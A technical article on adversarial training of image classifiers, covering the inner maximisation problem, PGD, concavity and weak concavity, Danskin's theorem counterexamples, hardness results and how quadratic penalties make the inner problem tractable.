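# Weakly concave inner maximisation in adversarial training and its quadratic penalty surrogates

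## Adversarial training as a minimisation with a maximisation inside

Adversarial training trains a machine-learning model, usually an image classifier, so that small deliberate changes to an input do not change the model's output. At each training step, an algorithm searches for the small change that most increases the model's error, and the model is then trained on the changed input instead of the original. Mathematically, the problem is to minimise, over the model's parameters, the maximum error over the possible changes. For a large neural network, no practical algorithm is guaranteed to find this maximum, because the function may have many separate peaks and reaching one does not reveal whether another is higher. One remedy is to subtract a quadratic penalty on the size of the change. If the penalty is large enough, and the function bends upwards by no more than a known amount, only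 one peak remains, but the penalty also makes the attack weaker.

An adversarial example is an input that is almost indistinguishable from a natural one but that the model misclassifies. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a small network in the ordinary way on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The network classified 99.2% of the test images correctly, but only 6.4% after a one-step attack that shifted each pixel by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

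The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) counts adversarial training among three classes of defence that have proven resilient, along with randomised smoothing (which returns the most likely answer under random noise) and formal verification (which proves robustness mathematically). Adversarial training usually reduces accuracy on clean data and always requires extra computation. NIST considers designing models that are both resistant and accurate an open problem.

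### The training problem

Let θ stand for the model's parameters and ℓ(θ; x, y) for the loss, a number that is large when the model does badly on input x with correct label y. Ordinary training chooses θ to make the average loss over the training examples small. Adversarial training first lets an imagined adversary add a perturbation δ to each input, of size at most ε:

min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(θ; xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ)

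Mądry and colleagues applied this formulation to neural networks, taking it from robust optimisation, where similar ones go back to the statistician Abraham Wald. They wrote the objective as an expectation over the data distribution. Because training sets are finite in practice, *Non-convex Min-Max Optimization* (Razaviyayn, Huang and colleagues, 2020) uses a sum over examples instead. For fixed θ, the inner maximisation searches for the perturbation that raises the loss most, which is the same as attacking the model. The outer minimisation trains θ against the perturbations this search returns.

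The size of δ is measured with a norm. Work on images mostly uses the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. The other common choice is the Euclidean norm, the ordinary length of δ, which appears in the quadratic penalty. Limiting either norm is only a rough way to ensure that the changed image looks the same to a person. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe robustness within such a limit as necessary but not sufficient for robustness in general. A model may be robust to every change within the limit and still fail on a slightly rotated image.

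If the inner maximum is small for some example, then no allowed perturbation of that example produces a large loss, whatever method the attacker uses. This guarantee makes the formulation attractive, but it applies only to the true maximum. Any perturbation that an algorithm finds gives only a lower bound, so a poor search underestimates the maximum and makes the model look more robust than it is.

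### One training step

The standard inner search is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts from a random δ in the allowed set and repeats the update

δ ← Π( δ + α · sign(∇δ ℓ(θ; x₀ + δ, y)) )

where x₀ is the clean input and α the step size. The gradient ∇δ ℓ holds, for every pixel, the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel's value rises. Taking the sign keeps only the direction, so every pixel moves up or down by exactly α. The projection Π then replaces the result by the nearest point of the allowed set; under an ℓ∞ limit this amounts to clipping each entry of δ to the range from −ε to ε. (The steps go uphill on the loss. The word "descent" survives because they go downhill on its negative.) A single step of size ε from the clean input is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM, the attack behind the 6.4% above.

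For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues took 40 steps of size 0.01 with ε = 0.3. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they took 7 steps of size 2 with ε = 8, both on the 0 to 255 pixel scale.

Call the perturbation that comes out δ̂. The outer part of the step is then an ordinary gradient step on the parameters at the perturbed input:

θ ← θ − η ∇θ ℓ(θ; x₀ + δ̂, y)

with η the learning rate. This treats δ̂ as a constant, although a slightly different θ would have led to a slightly different δ̂. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, justifies the shortcut when the loss is continuously differentiable and δ̂ is a true maximiser. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that neither condition holds for their networks and rely on experiment instead: the adversarial loss did go down steadily during training. Their MNIST network kept 89.3% accuracy under the strongest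 PGD attack they tried, and their CIFAR-10 network 45.8%, against 98.8% and 87.3% on clean images. With 7 inner steps, each update of θ takes eight gradient computations where ordinary training takes one.

### The vocabulary of slope and curvature

How well PGD can do depends on the shape of the loss as a function of δ, with θ fixed. The gradient and the Hessian describe that shape locally. The gradient is the vector of partial derivatives, and it points in the direction of steepest ascent. For f(t) = −t², it is the slope, −2t. The Hessian is the matrix of second partial derivatives. Its eigenvalues measure how sharply the graph bends along a set of perpendicular directions. An eigenvalue is positive if the graph bends upwards in its direction and negative if the graph bends downwards. With one variable, the Hessian is the second derivative, which for −t² is −2 everywhere.

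*Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods* (Garrigos and Gower, 2023) collects the exact definitions for minimisation, which apply to maximisation with the signs flipped. The geometric pictures below follow the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024).

| Property of f | Condition | Picture | One-variable example | Hessian eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
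| L-smooth | ‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x, y | at every point a bowl from above and a dome from below touch the graph | sin t, with L = 1 | between −L and L |
| Convex | the graph lies on or below every chord | a bowl, above all its tangents | eᵗ | at least 0 |
| Concave | −f is convex | a dome, below all its tangents | −t⁴ | at most 0 |
| μ-strongly concave | f + (μ/2)‖x‖² is still concave | below every tangent by at least a parabola | −t², with μ = 2 | at most −μ |

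The function −t² is strongly concave with μ = 2, the largest value possible, because adding t² to it leaves zero, which is still concave, and adding any more would make it convex. The function −t⁴ is also concave with a single maximiser, but it is not strongly concave for any μ > 0. It is so flat at its top that adding even a tiny positive multiple of t² produces a dip at zero with a peak on either side.

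Real networks can violate the smoothness assumption. The common ReLU unit computes max(0, t), whose slope jumps from 0 to 1 at t = 0, so no finite L bounds how fast the slope changes there.

### Why a concave inner problem is easy

PGD uses only the slope at the current point, so at best it can establish that no nearby perturbation has a higher loss. If the loss is concave in δ and the allowed set is convex, as a ball is, every local maximum is also global. Suppose δ̂ is a local maximum and some other allowed perturbation δ′ has a higher loss. The graph of the loss lies on or above the chord between the two, and the chord rises from δ̂ to δ′. Points on the segment right next to δ̂ therefore have a higher loss than δ̂, which contradicts its being a local maximum. The monograph *Convex Optimization* (2014) calls the equivalent fact for minima of convex functions a "local to global phenomenon"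 and attributes the success of algorithms on convex problems to it.

A concave function may have many maximisers. For example, min(0, 1 − |t|) attains its maximum, zero, at every point between −1 and 1. A μ-strongly concave function has at most one maximiser, because its value at the midpoint of any two points x and y exceeds the average of its values at x and y by at least (μ/8)‖x − y‖². If x and y were distinct maximisers, the value at their midpoint would exceed the maximum, which is impossible.

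It also changes the speed. Write D for the distance from the starting point to a maximiser δ*, and take plain gradient steps of size 1/L. For an L-smooth concave function, the theorems of Garrigos and Gower imply that after t steps the loss is within LD²/(2t) of its maximum. That is slow: to make the bound a thousand times smaller one needs a thousand times as many steps. For a function that is μ-strongly concave as well,

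‖δₜ − δ*‖² ≤ (1 − μ/L)ᵗ D²

so that each step removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining squared distance. Optimisers call this a linear rate. The number of steps needed grows like L/μ times the logarithm of the accuracy wanted, and Garrigos and Gower list the same growth for proximal gradient descent, a family of methods that includes projected steps.

Even when the inner problem is strongly concave, the guarantee is useful only if L/μ is small enough for the few inner steps that are practical in training. At L/μ = 10, seven steps are guaranteed only to roughly halve the squared distance, since 0.9⁷ is about 0.48, while forty steps reduce it to about 1.5% of its initial value. At L/μ = 100, seven steps guarantee a reduction of just 7%. These figures are for gradient steps, and the theorem does not cover the sign steps that Mądry and colleagues used.

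Without concavity, the guarantee is much weaker. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (2020) proves the standard result for smooth functions that projected gradient steps reach a point where one more step would hardly move them, and that the number of steps is at most proportional to 1/τ² for a tolerance τ. That point may be a local maximum well below the true maximum, since the result does not bound the gap between them. Mądry and colleagues describe the inner problem for neural networks as maximising a "highly non-concave" function.

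### Concave in δ, nonconvex in θ

The loss depends on both θ and δ, and we can infer little about its shape in one from its shape in the other. For neural networks, it is nonconvex in θ and remains so however we change the inner problem. We focus here on its shape in δ.

A toy function shows how different the inner and outer problems can be. Let f(θ, δ) = 4 sin θ + θδ − δ², where θ and δ are single numbers. For every θ, f is strongly concave in δ with μ = 2, and its unique maximiser is δ = θ/2. Substituting this gives the outer objective 4 sin θ + θ²/4. Although the inner problem can be solved exactly, the outer objective has several local minima, including one near θ = −1.4 and a higher one near θ = 4.2.

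Optimisation papers classify minimax problems by their shape in both θ and δ. Boţ and Böhm (2022), in *Alternating proximal-gradient steps for (stochastic) nonconvex-concave minimax problems*, note that adversarial training under an ℓ∞ limit is typically nonconvex–nonconcave. When the inner problem is concave, they show that θ converges to a nearly stationary point of the inner maximum, viewed as a function of θ, which need not be the best θ. Their method alternates a descent step on θ with an ascent step on δ. For a tolerance τ, the bound on the number of gradient evaluations grows like 1/τ⁶ when the inner problem is merely concave and like κ²/τ² when it is strongly concave, where κ is the condition number and corresponds to L/μ. Halving the tolerance therefore multiplies the bound by 64 in the concave case and by 4 in the strongly concave one.

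### The factor of one half

The constant ρ measures how far the loss is from being concave in δ. Subtracting (ρ/2)‖δ‖² from a ρ-weakly concave function makes it concave. The penalty strength is γ, and the penalty is always (γ/2)‖δ‖², with the Euclidean norm. The factor of 1/2 makes the second derivative of (γ/2)t² equal to γ, so subtracting the penalty lowers the curvature by exactly γ, and the inner problem is strongly concave when γ > ρ.

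Papers differ on whether the penalty includes a factor of one half. Boţ and Böhm, for instance, leave it out and write the penalised training problem with γ‖z − z₀‖², where z is the perturbed input and z₀ the clean one. For the same γ, their penalty removes twice as much curvature, so the condition γ > ρ becomes γ > ρ/2, and a value of 1.5 in their notation corresponds to γ = 3 in the convention with the half.

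## What goes wrong when the loss is not concave in the perturbation

For one training example, let ℓ(θ, δ) be the loss at the perturbed input and m(θ) its maximum over the allowed δ. Training requires a perturbation whose loss is close to m(θ) and a direction for updating θ that reduces m(θ). If ℓ is not concave in δ, an algorithm can get either one wrong.

### Ascent can stop at a poor local maximum

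For an input with a single pixel and a perturbation δ between −1 and 1, two ReLU units can produce the loss max(−δ, 3δ). This loss has a local maximum of 1 at δ = −1 and a global maximum of 3 at δ = 1. From any negative starting point, gradient ascent moves left and stops at the local maximum. The training loss is then 1 although the worst case is 3, and the outer step trains the model against δ = −1 instead of δ = 1.

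Something similar happens in real networks when the inner search is too crude. Lecture slides by Cevher (2023), *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks*, compare CIFAR-10 networks trained with different inner searches. The table below gives the test accuracy (%) of three of these networks under several attacks, at the best point of training and at the end. APGD is a version of PGD that sets its own step size. BETA, from *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023), takes each wrong class in turn and maximises its score minus the correct class's score.

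| Inner search in training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 40 steps | APGD | BETA, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, best | 81.96 | 94.26 | 42.66 | 41.56 | 40.30 |
| FGSM, end | 75.43 | 94.22 | 1.62 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| PGD, 10 steps, best | 83.71 | 51.98 | 45.91 | 44.36 | 43.64 |
| PGD, 10 steps, end | 83.21 | 47.39 | 39.45 | 42.62 | 40.21 |
| BETA, 20 steps, best | 82.11 | 54.01 | 49.20 | 45.27 | 46.91 |
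| BETA, 20 steps, end | 81.72 | 53.99 | 48.70 | 45.25 | 45.90 |

By the end of training, the FGSM-trained network classifies 94% of images correctly under the one-step attack it trained on, but almost none under APGD. Its accuracy under the one-step attack is even higher than on clean images. The training loss did not reflect this failure because the one-step search no longer found the perturbations that cause misclassification.

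A better search helps, but no algorithm can be fast and correct on every network unless P = NP. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, the paper that introduced the penalty-based training method WRM, prove that finding the worst perturbation of a ReLU network is NP-hard when each input coordinate may vary within an interval, as it may under an ℓ∞ limit. They start from 3-SAT, a standard hard problem: given a logical formula whose clauses each join three variables or negated variables with "or", decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause. The proof has two steps:

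- 3-SAT reduces to a yes-or-no version of the attack problem: does some allowed perturbation raise the loss to at least b? Sinha and colleagues take this step from earlier work by Katz and colleagues.
- The yes-or-no version reduces to the maximisation itself, since anyone who can compute the maximum need only compare it with b.

A fast algorithm for the inner maximisation would therefore solve 3-SAT fast, and nobody has found a way to do that.

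A ReLU network can encode a logical formula as follows. Each variable gets an input between 0 and 1, where 1 means true. The clause "a or not b or c" adds min(1, s) to the output, where s = a + (1 − b) + c, and each variable x adds |2x − 1|. ReLU units can compute both terms, because min(1, s) = 1 − max(0, 1 − s) and |2x − 1| = max(0, 2x − 1) + max(0, 1 − 2x). No term exceeds 1, so the output cannot exceed the number of clauses plus the number of variables. It reaches that total exactly when every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. Maximising the output over the inputs therefore decides whether the formula has a solution.

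The lemma shows that the problem is hard for some parameters θ, but it does not establish whether training produces such parameters.

### A gradient from one maximiser can point the wrong way

Suppose now that the inner search succeeds and returns a true maximiser. The outer step then relies on Danskin's theorem. If the allowed set is closed and bounded, and ℓ and its gradient in θ are continuous, the theorem gives the rate at which m changes as θ moves in a direction d:

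rate of change of m along d = max over all maximisers δ* of ⟨d, ∇θ ℓ(θ, δ*)⟩

where ⟨·,·⟩ is the inner product. If there is only one maximiser, the right-hand side is an ordinary directional derivative and ∇θ ℓ(θ, δ*) is the gradient of m. If there are several, m falls along d only if the loss falls at every one of them.

In an appendix, Mądry and colleagues derived the stronger corollary that the negative gradient at any single maximiser, if nonzero, is a descent direction for m. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) disproved this with a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*. Cevher, a co-author of that paper, uses a very short counterexample in his lectures. Let the loss be θδ with δ between −1 and 1, so that m(θ) = |θ|. At θ = 0 every δ is a maximiser. The gradient at δ = 1 is 1, so a descent step with learning rate η moves θ to −η and raises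 m from 0 to η, however small η is.

One might object that θ = 0 is already the best parameter, so every step has to raise m. With two parameters the same failure occurs where improvement is possible. Let θ = (a, b) and

ℓ(θ, δ) = 2aδ + b + δ², with δ between −1 and 1.

This loss is convex in δ, so its maximum lies at an end of the interval, and m(θ) = 2|a| + b + 1. At a = b = 0, both δ = 1 and δ = −1 are maximisers, with gradients (2, 1) and (−2, 1). If the search returns δ = 1, the step moves θ to (−2η, −η). The loss at δ = 1 falls by 5η, but the loss at δ = −1 rises by 3η. The worst-case loss m(θ) therefore also rises by 3η, whereas lowering b alone would have reduced it.

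The worst case can rise even without an exact tie. If a is a small positive number, δ = 1 is the only maximiser and its gradient is the true gradient of m, but the worst case still rises if η exceeds 4a/3, because the step moves θ past the kink at a = 0.

Latorre and colleagues propose Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), which uses several maximisers at once. As *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes it, the algorithm collects a finite set of adversarial examples, computes the parameter gradient for each, and looks for the shortest weighted average of these gradients, with non-negative weights that sum to one. It then updates the parameters in the direction opposite to this average. In the example above, the shortest average of (2, 1) and (−2, 1) is (0, 1), with equal weights, and a step against it lowers m by η.

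On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues found that DDi raised robustness faster than PGD early in training, and more stably, for networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation (a layer that rescales activations using the statistics of the current batch). PGD training still did better for networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, which are closer to what practitioners use. Latorre and colleagues report that current theory cannot explain this. Cevher adds in his slides that the lack of descent does not seem to matter in practice.

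The two-parameter example suggests one reason. After the bad step, a is negative, so δ = −1 is the only maximiser and its gradient is (−2, 1). The next step brings θ to (0, −2η), where m is 2η lower than at the start, the same decrease as two DDi steps would give. In this example m is convex in θ, and for such functions a variant of Danskin's theorem shows that the gradient at any maximiser is a subgradient. Descent methods that use subgradients are known to converge if the steps shrink suitably. A network's worst-case loss is not convex in θ, so the example only makes the experimental result less surprising.

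All of this assumes true maximisers, which PGD does not guarantee. The counterexample does not refute a weaker claim by Mądry and colleagues, that a gradient step at a true adversarial example reduces the loss at that example. The step may raise the loss at other examples. A non-optimal perturbation can also stop training. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a case in which the gradient at such a perturbation is zero, so gradient descent cannot change θ.

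### Kinks in the worst-case loss and generalisation

In the two-parameter example, the gradient of m jumps from (−2, 1) to (2, 1) as a passes through zero, although ℓ is smooth. This happens because the maximiser switches from one end of the allowed interval to the other.

Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, start from a bound on such jumps. Suppose that moving the input by one unit changes the gradient ∇θ ℓ by at most K, and that moving θ by one unit changes it by at most L_θ. Then the gradients of m at two parameter vectors differ by at most

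L_θ ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + 2Kε.

The second term remains even when θ₁ and θ₂ are arbitrarily close. It bounds how much the gradient can change when the perturbation crosses the allowed set, whose diameter is 2ε. In the two-parameter example, K = 2 and ε = 1, so the term equals 4, which is the size of the jump.

From this, Xiao and colleagues derive a bound on the generalisation gap, the difference between the average worst-case loss on new data and on the training data. Imagine training twice by stochastic gradient descent, which takes one random example per step, on two datasets of n examples that differ in a single example. If the two trained models always end up with nearly the same loss, no single example matters much, and the gap is small. Assume that m is convex in θ, that ℓ changes by at most G when θ moves by one unit, and that the learning rate η is at most 1/L_θ. At a step where both runs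 draw the same example, a smooth convex loss could not push the two parameter vectors further apart, but the jumps can, by up to 2Kεη. At a step where they draw the differing example, which has probability 1/n, the vectors can separate by a further 2Gη. Over T steps the expected separation is at most ηT(2Kε + 2G/n), and multiplying by G turns it into a difference in loss:

generalisation gap ≤ (2GKε + 2G²/n) ηT

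More data shrinks the second term but not the first. If G = K = 1 and ε = 8/255, the two terms are equal at about n = 32, and beyond that extra data hardly improves the bound. If the inner problem were strongly concave, m would be smooth and the first term would disappear. For smooth losses, a sufficiently strong quadratic penalty has the same effect.

Xiao and colleagues use the constant term to explain robust overfitting. In adversarial training, accuracy on attacked test images often starts to fall while accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising. The bound grows with T, so it is smaller when training stops early, and early stopping does help in practice. But a large upper bound does not prove a large gap. Xiao and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order ε√T, but on how far apart the two parameter vectors can end up, not on the gap.

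The table above gives a reason to doubt that kinks fully explain the overfitting. Between its best checkpoint and the end of training, the PGD-trained network lost more than six points of accuracy under 40-step PGD, while the BETA-trained one lost half a point. BETA training also maximises a non-concave function, so nothing in its design makes the worst-case loss smooth. Changing what the adversary maximises was enough on its own to remove most of the overfitting.

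### Minimisation and maximisation do not commute

Choosing θ before the adversary chooses δ is never better for the model than choosing it afterwards:

max over δ of min over θ of ℓ(θ, δ) ≤ min over θ of max over δ of ℓ(θ, δ)

Sion's minimax theorem gives conditions under which the two sides are equal. In its simplest form, it requires θ and δ to range over convex sets, at least one of them closed and bounded, and ℓ to be continuous, convex in θ and concave in δ.

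The loss ℓ(θ, δ) = (θ − δ)², with both variables between −1 and 1, is not concave in δ. If the adversary commits first, the model sets θ = δ and the loss is 0. If the model commits first, its best choice is θ = 0, and the adversary then picks δ = 1 or δ = −1, for a loss of 1. No fixed δ can therefore replace the adversary. Training fully against δ = 1 moves the model to θ = 1, where δ = −1 gives a loss of 4. Training against δ = −1 then moves it to θ = −1, and the cycle repeats. Training therefore has to search for new perturbations as θ changes, instead of computing one set of adversarial examples in advance.

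Randomising the perturbation closes the gap in this example. If the adversary picks 1 or −1 with equal probability, the average loss is θ² + 1, whose minimum over θ is 1. The average loss is linear in the adversary's probability distribution, and hence concave, so Sion's theorem applies again as long as the loss is convex in θ. The loss of a neural network is not convex in θ, so concavity in δ alone would not be enough to justify exchanging the minimum and maximum.

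Alternating updates may not find an equilibrium even when one exists. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues study a linear classifier with a unique and robust equilibrium, and prove that training may still fail to converge if the model and adversary take turns playing their best response.

### The evidence from random restarts

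Experiments with PGD are more encouraging than these failures suggest. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from many random points in the allowed set and found that the runs ended at distinct local maxima with similar loss values. They concluded that the inner problem, although not concave, is tractable in practice. A later seminar talk by Cevher, *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, shows the same pattern. Perturbations from different starting points stay well apart, while their losses cluster around a value much higher than the clean loss.

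Similar losses across random restarts do not establish how close those losses are to the maximum. Suppose an image has 784 pixels, as in MNIST, and the loss is the sum over all pixels of max(−δᵢ, 3δᵢ), with each δᵢ between −1 and 1. A random start is equally likely to put each δᵢ below or above zero. Ascent then moves it to −1, where it adds 1 to the loss, or to 1, where it adds 3. The final loss therefore averages 1,568 with a standard deviation of 28. Even with a hundred thousand restarts, the highest final loss would very probably be below 1,750, but the true maximum is 2,352. The final losses are close together because each is a sum over many independent pixels. Pixels in a real network interact, so this example does not model an image classifier.

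Stronger attacks test the claim more directly. For the PGD-trained network at its best checkpoint, accuracy was 46.74% under 10-step PGD, 45.91% with 40 steps, 44.36% under APGD and 43.64% under BETA. The 10-step attack thus missed perturbations for about three images in a hundred, a real error but a smaller one than the collapse of the FGSM-trained network. The ranking of the attacks can also change. At the end of training, 40-step PGD reduced the same network's accuracy more than APGD did. The lowest accuracy under any of the attacks is the best available upper bound on true robustness. These results support PGD as a training method for such networks, although accuracy in the true worst case could be lower still.

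Part of the shortfall may come from the loss rather than the search. Cevher compares two perturbed images in a four-class problem. For the first, the model assigns probability 0.49 to the correct class and 0.51 to a wrong one, so it misclassifies the image. For the second, it assigns 0.26 to the correct class and slightly less to each of the others, so it still classifies the image correctly. The usual cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability, is about 0.71 for the first image and 1.35 for the second. Between these two images, even maximising this loss perfectly would select the one that the model classifies correctly.

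### The first-order stationary condition

Wang and colleagues proposed a way in 2019 to measure how well a search has solved the inner problem, without knowing the true maximum. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the perturbation at the point δ̂ where the search stopped. Under an ℓ∞ limit, their first-order stationary condition is the quantity

c(δ̂) = max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ⟨δ − δ̂, g⟩ = ε‖g‖₁ − ⟨δ̂, g⟩

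where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of g. It is the largest gain still available within the allowed set if the loss were a straight line with slope g. It is never negative, and it is zero if every pixel with a nonzero slope has already moved as far uphill as the limit permits. Computing it takes one gradient.

If the loss is concave in δ, it lies below its tangent at δ̂, so the true maximum exceeds the loss at δ̂ by at most c(δ̂). A small c(δ̂) then guarantees that δ̂ is close to optimal. Without concavity, this guarantee fails. In the one-pixel example at the start of this section, with ε = 1, the slope at the lower peak δ = −1 is −1, which gives c = 1 − 1 = 0. At the higher peak the slope is 3, which gives c = 3 − 3 = 0. So c is zero at both peaks, although the loss is 1 at the lower peak and 3 at the higher one.

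It is also misleading where the loss is almost flat, because c(δ̂) can never exceed 2ε‖g‖₁. A classifier that is extremely confident in the correct class has a tiny cross-entropy gradient, so c is tiny even at the clean input, before the search has taken a step. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* shows that some adversarial training schemes for language classifiers produced models whose confidence was so badly scaled that it disrupted the attacks' search, making the models appear up to three times as robust as they were. Rescaling the confidence at test time allowed the attacks to work again.

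## Weak concavity: definition, tests and size in networks

Some losses that are not concave in δ are much closer to concave than others. A function is ρ-weakly concave, for a constant ρ ≥ 0, if it becomes concave once (ρ/2)‖δ‖² is subtracted. When ρ = 0, this is ordinary concavity. The smallest ρ that works measures the function's sharpest upward bend. For example, sin t bends upwards most at t = −π/2, where its second derivative is 1, so its smallest ρ is 1.

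Optimisers more often state the property for minimisation, as weak convexity. A function f is ρ-weakly concave exactly when −f is ρ-weakly convex. Davis and Drusvyatskiy analysed stochastic gradient methods for weakly convex functions, and Liu, Rafique, Lin and Yang studied minimax problems that are weakly convex in one variable and weakly concave in the other. Hou, Xu and colleagues (2022) credit the definition to Böhm and Wright and to Liu and colleagues in *AdAUC*, a paper on adversarial training for ranking with imbalanced data. *AdAUC* subtracts a multiple of ‖x‖², where x is the whole input, instead of ‖δ‖². This gives the same ρ, because ‖x₀ + δ‖² and ‖δ‖² differ only by a linear function of δ, and adding a linear function does not affect concavity.

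### Three equivalent tests

Let g(δ) = f(δ) − (ρ/2)‖δ‖². Each standard test for whether g is concave becomes a test for whether f is ρ-weakly concave.

The chord test needs no derivatives. A concave g lies on or above its chords. Writing this in terms of f and collecting the quadratic terms gives, for every t between 0 and 1,

f((1 − t)δ + tδ′) ≥ (1 − t) f(δ) + t f(δ′) − (ρ/2) t(1 − t) ‖δ′ − δ‖²

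So f may dip below its chords, but only by a limited amount, which shrinks with the square of the chord's length.

If f is differentiable, g is concave exactly when it lies on or below its tangents, that is, when g(δ′) ≤ g(δ) + ⟨∇g(δ), δ′ − δ⟩. Since ∇g(δ) = ∇f(δ) − ρδ, this becomes

f(δ′) ≤ f(δ) + ⟨∇f(δ), δ′ − δ⟩ + (ρ/2)(‖δ′‖² − ‖δ‖² − 2⟨δ, δ′ − δ⟩)

The last bracket equals ‖δ′ − δ‖², which gives the quadratic upper bound

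f(δ′) ≤ f(δ) + ⟨∇f(δ), δ′ − δ⟩ + (ρ/2)‖δ′ − δ‖²

If f is twice differentiable, the Hessian of g is the Hessian of f minus ρ times the identity matrix, so every eigenvalue falls by ρ. So g is concave exactly when no Hessian eigenvalue of f exceeds ρ at any point.

The quadratic upper bound also limits what an attacker can gain. Starting from the clean input, where the loss has slope ‖g₀‖, a perturbation of length ε raises the loss by at most ε‖g₀‖ + ρε²/2. Raising it by c therefore takes a perturbation of length at least

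(‖g₀‖/ρ) (√(1 + 2ρc/‖g₀‖²) − 1)

With ‖g₀‖ = c = 1, this length is 1 when the loss is concave, 0.5 when ρ = 4 and 0.25 when ρ = 24. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues derived the same formula from a quadratic approximation of the loss, with the top Hessian eigenvalue at the clean input in place of ρ. If the loss is ρ-weakly concave, the formula holds without approximation.

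### Smoothness implies weak concavity

An L-smooth function is L-weakly concave. The proof follows the straight line from δ to δ′. After a fraction t of the way, the gradient has changed by at most Lt‖δ′ − δ‖, so the slope along the line exceeds its starting value by at most Lt‖δ′ − δ‖². Integrating over t from 0 to 1 gives the quadratic upper bound with ρ = L. Sinha and colleagues rely on this bound, so they state their condition on the penalty strength in terms of L.

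The converse fails because weak concavity limits only upward curvature. The function −t⁴ is concave, so ρ = 0, but no finite L bounds how fast its slope changes as t grows. Even when both constants exist, they can differ greatly. The two-pixel loss δ₁² − 500δ₂² has Hessian eigenvalues 2 and −1000, so L = 1000 but ρ = 2. A penalty chosen to exceed L rather than ρ would be 500 times stronger than necessary.

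### The logistic loss

Even a linear classifier has an inner problem that is not concave. Take labels y = 1 and y = −1, a weight vector w and the logistic loss log(1 + exp(−y w·x)). Let s = 1/(1 + exp(−y w·x)) be the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. Differentiating twice in x gives

gradient = −(1 − s) y w,  Hessian = s(1 − s) w wᵀ

The Hessian has one nonzero eigenvalue, s(1 − s)‖w‖², in the direction of w. This eigenvalue is positive, so the loss is convex in x. The factor s(1 − s) reaches its maximum of 1/4 at s = 1/2, on the decision boundary, so the smallest valid constant is ρ = ‖w‖²/4.

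Despite this, the inner maximum is easy to find. The loss depends on δ only through w·δ, so the worst perturbation of Euclidean length at most ε is −εy w/‖w‖. Concavity is sufficient but not necessary for an easy inner problem.

The constant also depends on choices that don't affect the classifier's decisions. Doubling w quadruples ρ and makes the model more confident without moving the decision boundary. Measuring pixels from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 divides ρ by 255², or about 65,000. Values of ρ from different papers are therefore comparable only if the inputs and losses have the same scale.

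For a neural network with two classes, replace y w·x by the margin M(x), the score of the correct class minus the score of the other. The Hessian of the loss becomes

s(1 − s) ∇M ∇Mᵀ − (1 − s) ∇²M

If the slope of M never exceeds G and no eigenvalue of ∇²M is below −K, then ρ is at most G²/4 + K. The first term comes from the loss function and is present even in a linear model, while the second comes from the network's curvature. In *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022) use the multi-class version of this split to explain why penalising a network's slope also reduces its curvature.

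### Why ReLU networks fall outside the definition

The function |t| is not weakly concave for any ρ. Apply the chord test to the points −h and h, whose midpoint is 0. The test requires

0 ≥ h − ρh²/2

which fails for every h between 0 and 2/ρ. A larger ρ only shrinks the range of h in which the test fails. Subtracting (ρ/2)t² from |t| leaves two peaks, at t = 1/ρ and t = −1/ρ, with a dip at zero between them. With ρ = 100 the peaks are at 0.01 and −0.01. A stronger penalty pulls them closer together but never merges them. A downward kink causes no such trouble, since −|t| is concave.

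A ReLU unit in the first layer of a network has a kink wherever its input a·x + b is zero. If the loss rises with the unit's output, the kink is convex. One convex kink inside the allowed set rules out weak concavity for every ρ, and a network with many units whose output weights have both signs will almost always have some. The exception is when the set is so small that no unit switches on or off within it, because the network is then linear there and the loss is smooth.

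The scores of a ReLU network are piecewise linear, so their Hessian is zero at almost every input, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out. This does not show that ρ = 0, because the Hessian test requires second derivatives everywhere, and they do not exist at the kinks.

Replacing ReLU with a smooth activation solves the problem in principle. Sinha and colleagues suggest sigmoids or exponential linear units (ELUs). The table gives the range of the second derivative for common choices. *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (Singla and Feizi, 2020) derives the values for softplus, sigmoid and tanh, and the others follow by differentiation.

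| Activation | Formula | Second derivative |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, t) | no finite upper bound at the kink |
| ELU | t if t > 0, otherwise eᵗ − 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Softplus | log(1 + eᵗ) | 0 to 0.25 |
| SiLU | t/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) | about −0.04 to 0.5 |
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) | −0.096 to 0.096 |
| Tanh | tanh t | −0.77 to 0.77 |

The second derivative of ELU jumps from 1 to 0 at t = 0, but its slope is continuous, so the quadratic upper bound still holds. All the smooth activations in the table also have bounded slopes. A network built from them and linear layers with finite weights therefore has a finite ρ. Other layers can bring the kinks back. For example, max-pooling, which keeps the largest of several values, has upward kinks.

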